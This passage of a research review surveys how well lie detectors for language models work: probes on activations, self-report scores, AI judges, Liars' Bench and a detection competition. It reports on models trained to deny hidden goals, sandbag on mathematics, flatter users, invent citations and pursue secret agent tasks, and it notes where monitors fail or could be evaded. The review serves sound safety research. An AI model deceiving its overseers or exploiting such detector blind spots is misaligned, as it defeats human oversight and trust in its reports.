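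These tests are easier than ordinary monitoring because the method usually compared a lie with an honest answer to the same question, and an overseer rarely has that honest answer. When Nyoma compared answers to different questions on the smallest of the newer models, fabrications also had a higher residual rank than honest answers (0.208 versus 0.176), so a high value could mean the model was unsure.

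Prompts that ask for a lie are also longer, and length alone can raise the residual rank. Nyoma checked this on one model by padding the honest prompts with a repeated "Note:" until the lengths matched, and the residual rank was still higher for the lie on all 20 facts. But a role-playing instruction adds more varied text than a repeated word does, so the check may not remove the whole effect of the instruction.

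*Rift* also tests linear probes. A probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. But the lies all used the same role-playing template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have recognised the template. Other probes transferred between model families with an average AUROC of 0.933, or 0.821 when the way of requesting the lie also changed. When prompts were padded to the same length, the AUROC for one of these transfers, from a Qwen model to Microsoft's Phi-3, dropped from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma could not tell whether differences in length had produced the original result or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

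Nyoma took the direction that separated lies from truths in a model's activations and added it while the model answered honestly. If the direction caused lying, the model should have given plausible false answers, but it didn't for any of the eight facts tested. Subtracting the direction while the model lied never made it give the true answer. A direction can therefore help a probe identify lies even if adding or subtracting it does not control whether the model lies.

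### What a probe may have learned instead of lying

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If every dishonest example comes with an instruction to deceive, the probe can separate them by detecting the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model, varying the instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%, so the topic seems to matter little. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but each new pair of instructions changed both the wording and the intention it suggested, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

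Some errors suggest that probes flag departures from a role as lies. In one test, a Gemma model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and a probe trained with the original Goldowsky-Dill instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a set of such questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

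von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model reliably said as an ordinary assistant. At first, the true answers came with an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones with a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the same persona prompt.

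They also built three tests in which a true answer lacked something that usually goes with truth:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **Persona's belief.** The prompt described a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets. The false answer used them, and the true answer used round ones.

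These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3, by what each probe learned from:

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
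| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first probe fell below 0.5 once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The first four probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, which means they tended to rate an answer as more honest when it followed the formatting instruction, even though it was false.

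This test is partly unfair to probes that aim to detect intentions. In the column for the same persona prompt, the researchers inserted both answers, so the model produced neither. A model playing a flat-earther may also not intend to deceive anyone. But a probe that rates false arithmetic as honest because it has the right brackets is responding to something other than honesty.

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training examples include questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so the model must disobey to tell the truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confusions. The score of 0.976 with the same persona prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such personas. Even so, von Klinski and colleagues expect that probes confuse lying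 with other things the researchers did not test. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the last three tests but only 0.171 with the same persona prompt.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that a model's activations can still distinguish truth from falsehood even when a probe fails to detect the difference. Truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had AUROCs near zero in some deceptive contexts, meaning they ranked nearly every true-false pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the model's final layer.

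### Why a chatbot user cannot run a probe

A probe needs each token's activations from the layer it was trained on, which commercial chatbots and their APIs do not provide. A probe also has to be trained on the model it will read, because the same position in another model's activations can mean something different. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for each model.

An outsider with suitable hardware can run a finished reply through an open-weight model and probe that model instead, as Obeso and colleagues did to detect fabricated details. *AgentDecept* did the same with transcripts from Google's Gemini, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the second model. Such a probe might detect that a report contradicts a tool result earlier in the transcript. But it reads the second model's activations, so it has no direct access to information that Gemini had but left out of the text.

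Probing is much easier for the company that runs a model, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

### What Google and Anthropic use probes for

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The published experiments examined users' prompts rather than the model's replies, so they did not test whether Gemini was telling the truth.

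Anthropic also uses probes against misuse. In a 2025 post, the company reported testing linear probes as a way to detect harmful content with little compute. In 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a system in which a probe screens every exchange with Claude for content such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system adds about 1% to the compute required.

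Anthropic says in its announcement that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of "deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores real traffic without acting on the results, so the figure is probably the share of harmless queries the system would have blocked.

Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview also has probes that monitor for prohibited cyber activity, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the model's official documentation.

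In these documents, Anthropic's closest equivalent to a lie detector is a check on training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes monitoring internal activations during reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks for rewards. *White-Box Interpretability*, another outside summary, describes a system that flags transcripts with unusually strong activity in particular internal features. The system found episodes of strategic manipulation and rule-breaking, but it looked for many kinds of bad behaviour and examined training transcripts rather than conversations with customers.

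Misuse is easier for a probe to detect than lying. Developers can usually label a request as harmful by reading it, but to label a statement as a lie they also need evidence of what the model believed. A second classifier can also check exchanges that a misuse probe flags and clear any false alarms. This may not work for lies, because a lie often reads the same as an honest answer.

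## How lie detectors fare beyond lies told on instruction

Researchers can be fairly sure which of a model's answers are lies when they tell it to lie about something it knows, but less sure when training has taught it to say something false, because it may now believe what it says. In 2026, Cooney and colleagues trained models to deny hidden beliefs and looked for evidence that the models held those beliefs. Probes and a token-probability classifier that had worked well on instructed lies did much worse on these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on some of the same models with larger probes. But a much simpler measure, the probabilities a model assigned to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful, worked about as well.

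### Checking what a model believes

Any evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes, and these may be easier to detect than others. Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds:

- **Behaviour.** The model states the belief elsewhere, for example in its reasoning, or acts on it in a task where it matters.
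- **Activations.** Tools that interpret the model's internals find signs of the belief, although it is hard to get reliable evidence this way.
- **Origin.** The prompt supplied the belief, or the model's training was of a kind that should have instilled it.

They don't claim that any of these checks is enough alone. A check can even create the belief in the model, for instance if researchers start the model's answer with words that reveal part of the secret.

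Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The teams that built three of the families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams had trained models to underperform on tests, and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A model can learn to answer badly whenever the prompt lacks a password, yet have no sense that it is holding back.

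Among the open-weight families, the evidence was strongest for models that assume the user has a particular gender and deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues gave these models new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly, such as translations where the grammar depends on it. One earlier model, which should have treated every user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Another, which should have treated every user as a man, assumed the user was a man 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own gender models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases when built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because it could answer some questions without considering gender.

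A model that denies having a goal is lying only if it knows it has that goal, and Llama 3.3, the base for many earlier model organisms, also gives unreliable accounts of itself. The unmodified model answered four of 22 questions about its goals with false confessions, such as that it had a hidden objective. A version that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective said yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective", no when asked about a "secret objective", and yes when asked about a secret objective to take over the world.

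### Liars' Bench and a follow-up study

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 labelled lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, according to *Red Team*, a call for new datasets by Cadenza Labs, whose researchers co-wrote the benchmark. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when under no direct pressure to lie.

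The benchmark classifies lies by subject and by cause. A model can lie about the world or about itself, including its abilities and past actions. The prompt may encourage the lie, or the model may have learned it in training.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), researchers in Bonn, used four of the datasets to study how well probes trained on one kind of lie detect other kinds. Their paper, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, is separate from the benchmark. They trained probes on simple lies, including fabrications from a collection called DolusChat, and tested them on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROCs of a standard linear probe at two depths in the model. For comparison, the last column gives the results of probes that were trained on half of each test dataset and read the model's activations after a follow-up question.

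| Lies in the test dataset | Probe a fifth of the way through | Probe two-thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denials that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denials that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

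An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe rated an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. They add that the large difference between their training examples and the benchmark's prompts probably contributed to the result. Training on a wider variety of lies did not help, since a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four tests.

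Some labels in the benchmark may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and it rejected the official answers to about 30% of them. It also rejected the official answer for 34% of Llama 3.3's replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. But random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain an AUROC of 0.13.

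A smaller study, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), also found that probes can miss information that the activations contain. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those tests reached 0.869 to 0.950.

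### From instructed lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training from doubts about belief. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The behaviours included the secret about gender, the invented citations, deliberate mistakes in mathematics when the question was in English, and uncritical praise for users who appeared to be researchers at Anthropic. One of the 14 resulting models didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

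To build each model, the researchers first wrote instructions that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected replies from a model following these instructions and had a second model make small corrections. They then trained the original model on the replies, including the reasoning, without the instructions. The finished model typically acknowledged the secret in its reasoning and then denied it in its answer. The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

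To test the detectors, they asked each model about its secret and about similar things it had no reason to lie about. A model with a belief about the user's gender would lie when asked whether it knew the gender, but answer honestly when asked whether it knew the user's age. They compared the results with those for instructed lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
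|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the figures are medians. The classifier in the last row follows the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues.

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, so the detectors still scored many lies above honest replies, but their thresholds no longer separated the two groups. The researchers had set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. If most lies also score below that threshold, the detector catches very few of them. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

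The drop could come from the training or from the type of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did no better on this version, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they have trouble with this sort of secret however the model acquires it. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so its lower score on the trained gender models probably comes from the training.

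The fourth detector was a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and the model's reasoning and rated how likely a lie was. It did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favored any detector that reads reasoning. On instructed lies, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't reason before they answer. Nobody had told the models to keep clues out of their reasoning, and a model that did so might be much harder for the judge to catch.

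Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a dangerous goal". They think detectors could more plausibly serve as one tool among several for finding unwanted behaviour. For that purpose, a detector can be useful even if it responds to something that tends to accompany lying rather than to lying itself.

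The trained models may not resemble a model that learned to lie in some other way. Their training examples came from a model following instructions, so the trained models may still behave like an instructed one. Both base models also belong to the same family, and the researchers didn't train any model to avoid the detectors. Training a model against a lie detector can produce honesty or evasion, according to the title of a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave.

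### Larger probes on the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues thought earlier probes might have failed because they were too simple and had too little training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half with a lie in the last reply. In most cases, a reader can identify the lie from the transcript or common knowledge, for example when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. The researchers could therefore use the same labels for every model without checking what each one believed. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, and the researchers added to these a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that was either true or false.

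They also built a larger probe, the axial probe. It is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer, so it can use patterns that span several layers or words.

They tested it on the seven behaviours from Cooney and colleagues, using the Qwen 3.6 versions, and on a model of their own that secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. Each model lied by denying its own hidden goal and truthfully denied having the other models' goals. The researchers removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and scored each denial by how much the probe's output changed when they supplied the answer "Yes" instead of "No".

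They compared the probe with what they call self-report, which uses only the probabilities that the model itself gives the two answers to the same question:

self-report score = ln *P*(No) − ln *P*(Yes)

Like the yes-or-no scores Pacchiardi and colleagues used, this score can rise after a lie even if the model still almost always answers "Yes".

The table shows each method's AUROC and the share of lies it caught with its threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest denials.

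| Hidden goal or belief | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protect animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praise Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invent citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promote itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| User is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
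| User is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Do badly at mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

On five of the eight models, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. Its median over all eight was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for self-report. At the 2% threshold, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies and self-report caught 39%.

Self-report needs only token probabilities, with no labelled examples or access to activations. It clearly beat the probe on the two gender models. Those models' yes-or-no probabilities reflected the belief, so the probe's weaker results on them can't simply mean that they lacked it.

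The result for the mathematics model is harder to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal at the moment someone asks. When they showed it an earlier exchange in which it had just got a mathematics problem wrong on purpose, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. Another tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, also did worst on this model. The mathematics model's reasoning tends to contain the phrase "I am trained to" underperform, while the gender models' reasoning contains "I know" the user's gender, and the researchers speculate that this makes the probe less accurate.

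This explanation only partly fits the evidence from Cooney and colleagues. Their mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions, so they seemed to hold the belief firmly while solving problems. They might still lose track of it in a conversation about themselves. But every lie in the test came with reasoning that acknowledged the secret, and the researchers removed that reasoning only afterwards.

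The Bird Labs model provides the clearest evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording. The model promotes the company only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. When they say the user is on the free plan, it behaves normally, and its denial of any hidden goal is true. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. This means that checking a model with a probe before release can miss a hidden goal that is active only for some users. A tester who spoke to this model only as a free user would find nothing.

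Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with the "Did you lie?" probe on honest answers to control questions, as Cooney and colleagues had done. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the new probe and 0.75 for the old one. The new probe could use the model's reasoning here, which revealed the secret. A single-layer linear probe trained on the new data scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the larger probe accounts for roughly half of the improvement even when the simple one uses its best layer. The studies differed in too many other ways to say where the rest came from. Both studies kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, so neither shows how well probes would detect a belief that never appears in the reasoning.

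The same approach worked on agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task. In one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best model that read only the agents' actions.

### Lies that nobody requested

A model in ordinary use has usually not been instructed or specially trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two situations closer to ordinary use. In one, they chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key listed a different answer. The model sometimes switched to that answer and argued for it without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and supplied the answer "Yes" for it.

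On all but the two smallest models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest replies. On the two smallest, it flagged honest replies far too often. Self-report also had an AUROC close to 1 on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. This is only partly a test of spontaneous lying, because the model chose the misleading answer but did not write the final "Yes".

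The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat false official positions. With the follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all the models except the smallest, while self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which removed 81% to 92% of each model's answers and left a set much easier to tell apart than a typical sample. A model that repeats an official position may believe it, although some of these models answered the same question truthfully on another attempt.

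*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a situation, stated a relevant fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to deceive. A second model judged which of the uninstructed replies were deceptive.

| Probe trained on | Balanced accuracy on instructed deception | Balanced accuracy on spontaneous deception |
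|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.980 | 0.934 |

A probe trained on spontaneous deception performed only slightly worse when tested on instructed deception. The drop was larger for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception. This difference was much greater when the probes also had to classify each reply as a fabrication, an omission or honest. In that task, the probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

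Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces in the activations, so a probe trained to detect them can easily detect the stronger traces of instructed deception. Another possibility is that the judge's imperfect labels kept the probe from relying on quirks of the prompts. The study tested one model in artificial situations, and the facts were always in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold for a secret that a model learned in training.

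### The Aletheia's Quest competition

Researchers who design both a detector and its tests may unintentionally choose tests that suit the detector. This is less likely in a competition that separates these roles. *Aletheia's Quest* (Cadenza Labs, 2026) announces such a competition, for which nine independent teams prepared datasets of lies for other teams to detect. Cadenza Labs ran it in July 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers access to the internals of large models.

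According to EleutherAI (2026), a research group that took part, 19 teams submitted detectors. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller model as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect's activations and token probabilities. During the contest, the teams could see their scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the average AUROCs over three families of models:

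| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' standard probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' "Did you lie?" probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's detector, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's detector, text and internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Access to the models' internals added little to EleutherAI's scores. On the last day, a team from Groningen overtook EleutherAI, averaging AUROCs of about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them. The final ranking was to depend on hidden test data, so these scores don't determine the winner.

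EleutherAI's text-only detector worked largely by checking facts. It first answered the user's question itself, then listed the claims in the suspect model's reply and checked whether any were false or misleading. This suited the contest because many of the practice lies were plain factual errors, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. Outside the contest, a detector like this could flag honest mistakes and might miss a falsehood about something only the suspect model knew.

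A judge can sometimes tell whether "I don't know" is a lie. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which a Gemma model had consistently answered correctly and half incorrectly. EleutherAI paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know, so the reply contained no clue. Three judges still separated the false denials from the others with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so what one knows is a good indication of what another knows. The judges had in effect estimated how easy each question was, without learning anything from the Gemma model's behaviour.

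EleutherAI's probes were much less consistent. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, by a statistically significant margin. EleutherAI's final detector used a probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claim the judge could check.

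EleutherAI also objects to the definition of lying that the contest took from Liars' Bench, because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker wants anyone to believe the statement. Liars' Bench labels one reply as deceptive even though it would not mislead any reader. In that reply, the model first explains that Ankara is in Turkey, then announces that it will give a deceptive answer and says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The definition can also miss true but misleading statements, such as an agent's report on a long task that leaves out what went wrong.

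### Misleading statements that are not false

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, illustrates such deception with an American court case. A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

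To test whether models can mislead in this way, Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest, a false and a misleading answer. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose the answer that would deceive without being false. After seeing two examples, a Gemma model chose it for 74 questions and a Llama model for 67. A Mistral model chose it for 22, fewer than expected from guessing.

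Berger then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and ran the probes on all the answers. Each probe had one version trained on single statements and another trained on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each version flagged the answers.

| Model and probe | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
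| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements flagged false answers much more often than misleading ones in all three models. This is expected, because a statement about African predators is misleading only as an answer to a question about hippos. The probes trained on dialogue flagged more of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. The Mistral results are the least reliable, because Mistral's dialogue probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

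Berger suggests that a probe can learn to recognise deceptiveness when it is given statements in conversation. But many of the misleading answers also fail to address the question, and the probes may have detected that instead. Honest but off-topic replies would test this, because a probe that detects deception should not flag them.
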